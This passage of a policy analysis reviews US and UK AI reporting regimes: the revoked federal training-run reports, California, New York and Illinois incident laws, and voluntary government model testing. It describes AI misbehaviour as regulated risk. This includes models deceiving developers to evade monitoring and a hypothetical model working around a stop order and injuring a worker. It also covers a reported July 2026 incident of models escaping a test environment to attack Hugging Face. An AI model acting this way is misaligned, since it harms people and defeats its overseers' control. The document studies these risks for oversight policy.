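Companies did answer the survey, since BIS later wrote that it had collected information through it. Their answers are secret, because the Act bars officials from publishing them unless the president decides that keeping them confidential would harm national defence. *AI disclosures*, the published record of Aaron Holmes's freedom of information request for the companies' reports, contains correspondence with NIST but none of the reports. BIS, a different part of Commerce, had run the survey. If almost no model in use had crossed the threshold by September, the answers were probably more about plans, security and computing clusters than about tests of finished models above it. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the answers gave officials any warning they didn't already have.

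### The proposed rule of September 2024

To make reporting regular, BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. It would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send questions about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety or national security risks.
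3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, after which it could stop until it had another large project.

The rule covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the US, but not a foreign developer training a model abroad. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models. It also changed the definition of a cluster, which now needed faster links between machines but no longer had to be in a single data centre.

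The questions about other risks went further than Biden's order. BIS presented them as required by section 4.2, but that section's list ends with red-teaming. The questions might have helped with a problem Wasil and colleagues had pointed out in July, that developers didn't have to report dangers they noticed outside formal tests, but they wouldn't have helped quickly. A company that started planning a large training run just after a quarterly deadline could wait three months to notify BIS, then take another month to answer its questions. The rule could have given officials a good picture of the industry, but it was a poor way to alert them to an emergency.

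Companies' complaints were mostly practical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the rule to be more specific, for example about whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster. It also asked BIS to keep reports secure and exempt them from freedom of information requests. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the computing thresholds. Thresholds do have a weakness, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally dangerous model without crossing them. But SIIA (2024), a trade group that represents nearly 400 information companies, recognised that BIS's national security expertise was a reason to give it the job.

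The paperwork seems manageable. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that's about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. An agency has an incentive to underestimate the burden of its own rule, but even ten times as much work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees per company. The open-ended questions were a more serious concern, since a company couldn't know in advance what BIS would ask. The risk of a leak was also more serious than the paperwork, because BIS would have held security details from every leading American developer.

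AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. BIS never finalised it. The comment period ended 101 days before Trump's inauguration, which left BIS very little time to answer comments and issue a final rule.

### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

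On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other orders and memoranda. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and criticised its policies on diversity, the border and climate, but gave no reason specific to AI.

Trump gave his reason for the revocation three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted to remove policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and to keep AI free of ideological bias. Neither this order nor the revocation order mentioned training runs, safety tests or the Defense Production Act.

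The revocation immediately ended Biden's instruction to collect reports and removed the main reason for BIS to finish its rule. Trump told officials to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal partly symbolic because agencies had already created more than 60 reports, guidance documents and councils under Biden's order, but it considered the fate of unfinished requirements uncertain.

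The underlying laws also survived. Section 4.2 had also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden explained to Congress in *House Document 118-75* that those duties rested on a national emergency over cyber attacks declared in 2015. Trump wrote to Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect, so a later president could use it again.

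As of early December 2026, no federal duty has replaced the one Trump revoked. His June 2026 order shares some tasks with Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it relies on voluntary access to models before release. California and New York have passed their own reporting laws, and the federal bills to regulate frontier developers are still pending.

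### Why the duty didn't last

The change of party best explains the desire to end the duty. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, two months before BIS published its rule, so the details of the rule can't have been the reason. But Trump's administration kept the government's model-testing institute under a new name, and in 2026 Trump wanted officials to see new models early. His administration seems to have objected to compulsion, and to Biden's order as a whole, more than to the government knowing about frontier models.

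Trump could end the reporting duty with a signature because Biden had created it by executive order. Only Congress could have repealed a statute, but Biden might never have got one passed.

Finalising the rule would probably have kept the reporting duty in place only a little longer. BIS would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it, but Trump told agencies to grant every available exemption while they worked on changes. The new Republican Congress could also have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn such a recent rule by simple majorities.

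There's less evidence that the legal basis mattered. No court ruled against the use of the Defense Production Act for AI reporting, and Trump didn't cite the legal basis as a reason for the revocation. It would have mattered more if Democrats had kept the White House, because companies might have challenged a final rule and Congress would still have had to renew the survey power in 2025.

Trump ended the duty even though it was narrow, perhaps because he never judged it separately. It was a small part of a long order that also dealt with civil rights, workers and immigration, and he revoked the whole order at once.

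## Incident reporting laws

Since President Trump ended the federal duty to report training runs and safety tests in January 2025, three states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report dangerous events. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027. The UK has no such law, although a British think tank argued for incident reporting in 2024.

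### What CLTR and RAND asked for

In the ten years to 2024, news outlets recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI systems, according to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* (CLTR, 2024). The paper urged the British government to stop relying on the news to learn about new kinds of harm. In aviation and medicine, authorities collect reports of failures and investigate them. Doing the same for AI would show regulators how systems go wrong in practice, help officials coordinate fast responses to major incidents, and give AISI early signs of larger dangers.

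Shaffer Shane listed cases that DSIT was likely to miss: an AI agent pursuing goals its developer never intended, a government system wrongly cutting off someone's benefits, someone using a model to develop a biological weapon, and a chatbot companion encouraging a user to kill himself, as one did in Belgium in 2023. This is a much broader idea of an incident than any of the three states has adopted.

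The recommended first steps were small:

1. Public bodies would report failures in the AI they used themselves, perhaps by extending the existing standard under which they publish details of their algorithms.
2. DSIT would ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps were.
3. DSIT would build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

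None of these steps put a duty on an AI company, and DSIT could have started all three without an Act of Parliament.

RAND went further toward compulsion a year later, when Somani and colleagues told governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and "potential incidents". The word "potential" matters because it could extend reporting beyond incidents that hurt someone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls those harm events and distinguishes them from near misses, which could have hurt someone but didn't. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A law that covers only harm events is easier to obey and produces fewer trivial reports, but for a new technology, near misses may be the only warning.

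### Three laws from one template

Two other state laws repeat most of the definitions in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) word for word: New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois column below gives the text that the state Senate passed. This text agrees with the account of the signed Act in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) on the 72-hour deadline, the recipients and the handling of audit reports.

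| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties 2028 |
| Who must report | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; universities' research is exempt | Same as California |
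| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
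| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle incident risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | Similar to California |
| Internal use of models | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York |
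| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
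- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or badly injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model taking one of a few actions, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

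None of the three laws defines "loss of control". Apollo Research noted in November 2025 that SB 53 and several other texts used the term although policymakers had no shared, practical understanding of it. If a frontier model steering a delivery vehicle ignored an instruction to stop and hit a cyclist, lawyers might disagree about whether that was a loss of control or a faulty product. A company that didn't want to report the incident would have reason to call it a faulty product.

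#### Small developers and penalties

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue including affiliates' exceeds $500 million, can be fined. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, suffer a reportable incident and not report it without risking a fine under any of these laws. For the companies that can be fined, California's penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to them than the fine.

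#### Who receives the reports

California and Illinois send reports to agencies that already manage emergencies. New York chose its financial regulator, which has taken 72-hour notices of cyberattacks from banks and insurers for years. In all three states, the recipient must review developers' reports and may share them with other parts of government. None of the laws lets the recipient order a developer to take containment measures. The states adopted little of the coordinating role that *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* recommended for the recipient.

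#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken any law. Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

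#### Models used only inside the company

The summaries on internal use may be the most useful part of the three laws for detecting loss of control, because they cover the private models that Wasil and colleagues had worried governments would never see. A large developer must now send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer must describe in its published safety framework how it assesses these risks, and must follow that framework, but it largely decides how thorough the assessments are. California also lets a developer set its own "reasonable" reporting schedule, while in New York and Illinois officials have to agree to it.

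#### Audits in Illinois

Critics had complained that California couldn't check what companies told it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois addresses this by requiring a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls and must explain any material departure from the rules. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Auditors could still miss a great deal, since the company pays them and the expertise they need is scarce. But they would have access to internal records, which no state official has under the California law.

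#### How the laws score

Item 2 of the scored list is that developers report both incidents and risks. All three laws are binding and match both elements, but the full score overstates the match because most of the incidents that RAND called "potential" fall outside the definition. Item 4 has three elements: a hotline, staff trained to recognise an AI emergency, and whistleblower protection. California and Illinois match two of these, and New York matches none. California and Illinois both let covered employees use an existing state hotline, whose staff need no training in AI. The reporting duties also clearly count as narrow.

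### One incident on three clocks

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue operates a frontier model in all three states and uses it to control robots in its own laboratory. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer orders the model to stop, but it continues and a robot arm breaks a technician's wrist.

At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, engineers find logs suggesting that the model received the order and worked around it. At 10 a.m. the following Monday, 8 March, an internal investigation confirms this. A broken wrist is a bodily injury, so the company has to report it in every state if a loss of control caused it.

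| State | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Tuesday 2 March, 2 p.m., when the logs give reason to believe it | Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. |
| New York | The same moment, or Monday 8 March, 10 a.m., if the company waits for a firm determination | Friday 5 March, 2 p.m., or Thursday 11 March, 10 a.m. |
| California | When the company "discovers" the incident, which could mean either date | Wednesday 17 March or Tuesday 23 March |

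New York's Act gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting either when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The Act does not specify which date governs, so a cautious company would use the earlier one. Illinois removed this ambiguity by mentioning only reasonable belief.

If the model still controls robots near people on Tuesday afternoon, the company may also have to give a 24-hour warning, because someone could be seriously hurt. The deadline would then be 2 p.m. on Wednesday in all three states. But the warning only has to go to an "appropriate" authority, such as the police. The officer who takes the call may not know what to do with it, and California's Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the incident for another two weeks.

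The time needed for investigations hardly justifies California's long deadline, because all three laws let a company file a brief report first and amend it later. From 2027, most large developers will have to meet the shorter deadlines anyway. That won't necessarily help California, since a report to Illinois doesn't count as a report to California and Illinois doesn't have to forward it.

If the technician had moved out of the way in time, nobody would have been hurt, and the company would have had nothing to report under the loss-of-control clause, even though the model behaved in exactly the same way. The company would have to report only if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to show from a swinging robot arm. In aviation, by contrast, near collisions are a standard subject for reports.

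### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had already passed a bill that would have covered more near misses. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September that year. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

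The shutdown clause required developers to be able to shut down their models but gave the state no power to do so itself. It still regulated how companies built and ran their models, and opponents argued that it would hamper research and discourage companies from sharing model weights, since a developer can't shut down copies held by others. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill.

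In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, undercuts this explanation because it also applies only to very large models. The two bills differed most in their controls on developers.

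The shutdown requirement disappeared in stages. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 describes an amendment to SB 53 that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The final law omits this disclosure requirement too. The same committee set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, compared with $500 million in the final law. In September, Assembly staff wrote that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

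The definition of an incident also narrowed, though this attracted less attention than the change to the shutdown clause. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, if its weights escaped or if its controls failed critically, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The event would not have had to injure anyone, so in the laboratory example the company might well have had to report the swinging arm even though it missed.

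Supporters of SB 53 see its limited scope as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks. This is a reasonable argument against requiring particular safety techniques, which may be obsolete in a year, but a weaker one for defining incidents narrowly, because lawmakers can't learn which risks are real if companies have to report them only after someone is hurt.

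The two bills come close to a controlled comparison, because the same senator wrote both and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both. SB 1047's reporting duty was narrow, but the bill also controlled the release of models, and Newsom vetoed it. The reporting duty that became law was in a bill without those controls. Other things also changed in the year between the two decisions, most importantly the advice Newsom was getting.

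#### Who influenced SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 names the group and the report in its opening findings. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener dated 9 July 2025, says the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. This is strong evidence that the group influenced the law.

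Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the working group's three leaders, was head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had co-written the 2023 call for a national registry of large AI models that Janjeva and colleagues cited. But he reached Californian legislators through a group that the governor had appointed, which gave his views more standing than a think-tank paper has.

RAND's report can't have prompted the July amendments, since it came out three weeks after them. CLTR's paper can't have originated the idea either, because SB 1047 already had an incident reporting duty in early 2024. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project formally sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. All three lobby for particular bills.

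### What New York gave up

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes before signing it in December. New York governors often agree to sign a bill in return for a "chapter amendment", a second law that rewrites the first, as Berman and Oberfield (2025) explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Hochul signed the RAISE amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed and replaced the original article.

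| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Near misses | Several kinds | Deception only | Several kinds | Deception only |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
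| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

The most significant provision removed from the bill was its ban on release. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, the original bill would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A company that reached that judgement would presumably hesitate to release the model anyway, and the ban might have encouraged companies not to write such judgements down.

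The change in what counts as an incident matters more for early warning. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the version passed in June treated alarming behaviour by a model as a possible safety incident. The amended Act uses California's definition, so in most cases New York now also requires a report only after an injury. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline, but it applies to far fewer events. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the original version's yearly safety reviews, which the amended Act replaced with a duty to review the company's published framework.

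The amendments also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The original Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act uses revenue instead, as California's law does, so a company with huge training costs and little income would have counted as large under the original version but doesn't now.

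The amended Act also gave New York a permanent office, funded by the large developers, which must register with it and name a contact person. The office can write its own regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask companies for more information after an incident without going back to the legislature. It is less clear whether the office could demand reports of near misses, because the Act itself defines a critical safety incident and a company would probably challenge any attempt to broaden that definition.

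On the course scale, the RAISE Act counts as weakened before it took effect. SB 53 counts as kept because all the cuts to it came before Newsom signed it.

### Why preemption hasn't removed the laws

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. If it had stayed in the bill, SB 53 might have been unenforceable when Newsom signed it.

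Because an executive order can't override state law, Trump's December 2025 order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and a threat to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept their AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. IAPP noted that it was the first major state AI law to pass despite the order.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a national AI policy that would override burdensome state laws, but Congress didn't enact it. New York finished amending its Act the same month, and Illinois passed a third state law in the summer. As of early December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals to regulate frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

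The simplest explanation for the laws' survival is that their opponents never had the votes in the Senate. The states also made their laws harder to attack by aligning them. Businesses' best argument for preemption is that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in California and New York could better withstand that argument. Illinois then used what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". To align its law, New York dropped its broader definition of an incident, so all three states now have the same gap in what must be reported.

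Each law also lets the state declare a federal reporting standard equivalent to its own, and developers can then follow the federal one instead. New York would require those developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California would not, so its officials might not learn of incidents at companies in their own state. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits.

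### What the laws have caught so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to produce evidence, and it has produced very little. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence. The state had published no count of reports by early December 2026. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined figures. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the interesting details to avoid identifying companies.

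SB 53's best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The law failed that test, because the state said the incident didn't meet its threshold for reporting, according to Pho. That reading is understandable, since nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its definition would plausibly have covered the attack, because a model had acted in a way no user requested and the controls on it had failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

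A month later OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that "could" defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Extending the law to unreleased models would achieve little by itself, because SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use and its reporting form has to ask about them. The word "could" is more useful because it removes the need for an injury. The proposal is still limited to attacks on third parties, so developers would not have to report a model that escaped its test environment but did nothing to anyone else.

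California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit shows that a state can pursue a developer after an incident becomes public, even without an incident report. It's poor evidence that the reporting duty works, since the state had already said that no report was due and learned of the attack because the companies disclosed it.

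Officials can fix some of this without new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. It also discusses how the state should sort the reports it receives. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should make it easier for at least some of this advice to reach the office. But only the legislature can remove the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the statute.

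### What Britain still doesn't hear about

CLTR's 2024 proposal has not led to a British law. As of early December 2026, AI developers have no general duty to report incidents to the UK government, and DSIT has not announced a national incident database. Item 3 of the scored list, under which the government would systematically collect and analyse incidents and circulate the findings, therefore has no legal force.

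CLTR's first steps cost companies nothing, needed little money and gave nobody new powers, so the proposal's breadth can't explain the delay. They did need a minister to prioritise incident reporting before a disaster forced the issue. Each government since 2023 has had a larger AI bill to discuss, postpone or rewrite, and a small administrative job is easy to put off when officials expect legislation to deal with it.

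Other British laws cover some AI incidents without being designed to. An organisation that suffers a serious breach of personal data must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, whether a person or an AI model carried out the attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a 24-hour reporting duty for serious cyber attacks. Both duties fall mainly on the victim. If an American model broke into a British company's systems, the company might have to report the breach without knowing that an AI system was responsible, while a developer that knew would have no duty to tell the British authorities.

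A failure with no outside victim would leave even less of a record. If a model in a London laboratory deceived its developers or resisted shutdown during a test, AISI would find out only if the company chose to report it. The same is true of many of the failures Shaffer Shane worried about, including mistakes by the government's own systems that no journalist notices.

The American laws don't fill the gap. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government, the state legislature, the governor and other state agencies. It doesn't list foreign governments, so the British government might not receive a warning about a model that millions of British people use unless the US government or the developer shared it.

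## Government testing of models and early warning

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong, so the US and UK governments also test some new models before public release. They do this by agreement with the companies, because neither country's law requires developers to allow it. Think tanks had asked for more, including government inspectors inside AI companies and a legal duty to report dangerous capabilities.

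### The early warning system that IAPS proposed

AI companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyber attacks or copying themselves to other computers. In 2024 it wasn't clear what should happen when a test found one. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a response in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for FAS, which aimed to give defenders as much time as possible before news of a capability became public or leaked.

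Their example works like this:

1. While developing a model, a company finds that it can detect and exploit flaws in simulated IT systems on its own.
2. The company reports this to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that ran Biden's survey of developers. BIS acts as a clearinghouse, which means it sorts the reports and sends each one to whoever can act on it.
3. BIS passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats to critical infrastructure.
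4. CISA checks the finding, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the model to find flaws in the operators' systems and patch them.

Congress would require reports from anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden set. Officials could lower it if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, or raise it if models of that size turned out to be harmless. Companies would report all their tests for dangerous capabilities, along with their safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competitor.

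Kraprayoon and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies at first, and asked for an annual budget of $8 million. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which seems cheap for information that might reveal a new route to a biological weapon.

A separate working group of agencies, companies and civil society would respond to each type of danger, including loss of control. The longer IAPS report behind the memo, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), found that no agency was clearly responsible for dangers specific to AI, such as deception by a model. Many of the experts interviewed for it also complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much if they fear liability, or too little if they fear their reports won't be legally protected.

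Like Biden's reporting duty, the proposal required companies to report any tests they ran but did not require them to run any. The memo partly made up for this by recommending that independent researchers be invited to submit reports and that whistleblowers be protected.

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted Congress to require reporting by statute, partly because they feared the next administration might revoke Biden's reporting requirement. Trump revoked it, and Congress has not replaced it. The revocation also weakened the case for using BIS, which they had chosen partly because it was already receiving companies' reports.

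### Interviews and resident inspectors

Wasil and colleagues wanted an agency such as CISA or the US AI Safety Institute to interview employees of frontier companies regularly, because written reports cover only the questions on the form. Officials would ask employees which of a model's capabilities most impressed or worried them, what the company's safety plans were, and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

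The question about research matters most in the loss-of-control scenario, where one generation of models makes a company's research two to three times faster and the next makes it ten times faster. An official who asked that question every few months would notice the jump, even if no formal test had flagged the model as dangerous. But if interviews depended on the company's consent, the company could choose who attended and might not invite the most worried employees.

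Wasil and colleagues also wanted auditors to work inside the companies, with privileged access to security information. They took the idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations full-time resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the same inspectors as a precedent for checking compliance with an agreement to restrict AI research.

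A nuclear inspector can check a plant against the conditions of its licence, and the regulator can act if the plant breaks them. American AI companies have no such licence, so an inspector who saw something alarming could report it but would have few rules to enforce. Such a report would still be useful for early warning.

Neither government has announced regular interviews of this kind. The proposal for resident inspectors has advanced slightly further, because the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

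### Voluntary testing under two presidents

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

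Trump's administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and announced that the institute would become CAISI. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also compare American AI with rival countries' AI, look for backdoors in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

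The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It didn't mention loss of control, but the phrase could cover it. It would be hard to deny that the risk is demonstrable after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

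Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version may refuse to help with a weapon even though it is capable of helping, so testers would not see that capability. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards and use it.

NIST did not say what the 40 evaluations found or whether any company delayed a release because of one. So the number shows that companies cooperate, but not that testing has made their models safer.

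The voluntary agreements outlasted the binding duty to report, perhaps because they gave Trump's officials information without requiring them to defend a regulation. The companies also had reason to stay on good terms with the new administration.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had campaigned against the order overnight, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

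The draft gave the government no power to block anything. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but the May text explicitly ruled out mandatory approval. Musk's company xAI had signed its testing agreement with CAISI 16 days earlier, so he probably didn't object to government testing itself. He more likely worried that a voluntary scheme would later become compulsory. In a client note for the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, described this as a general fear in the industry.

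Trump signed a very similar order in private on 2 June. The main change was to shorten the government's early look at a model from up to 90 days in the draft to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The final order also had the agencies consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly.

Cooksey called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought Sacks had lost the larger fight. That seems right, since the campaign delayed the order by 12 days and changed one important number but left the rest of the testing scheme in place.

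### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The scheme is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to set it up.

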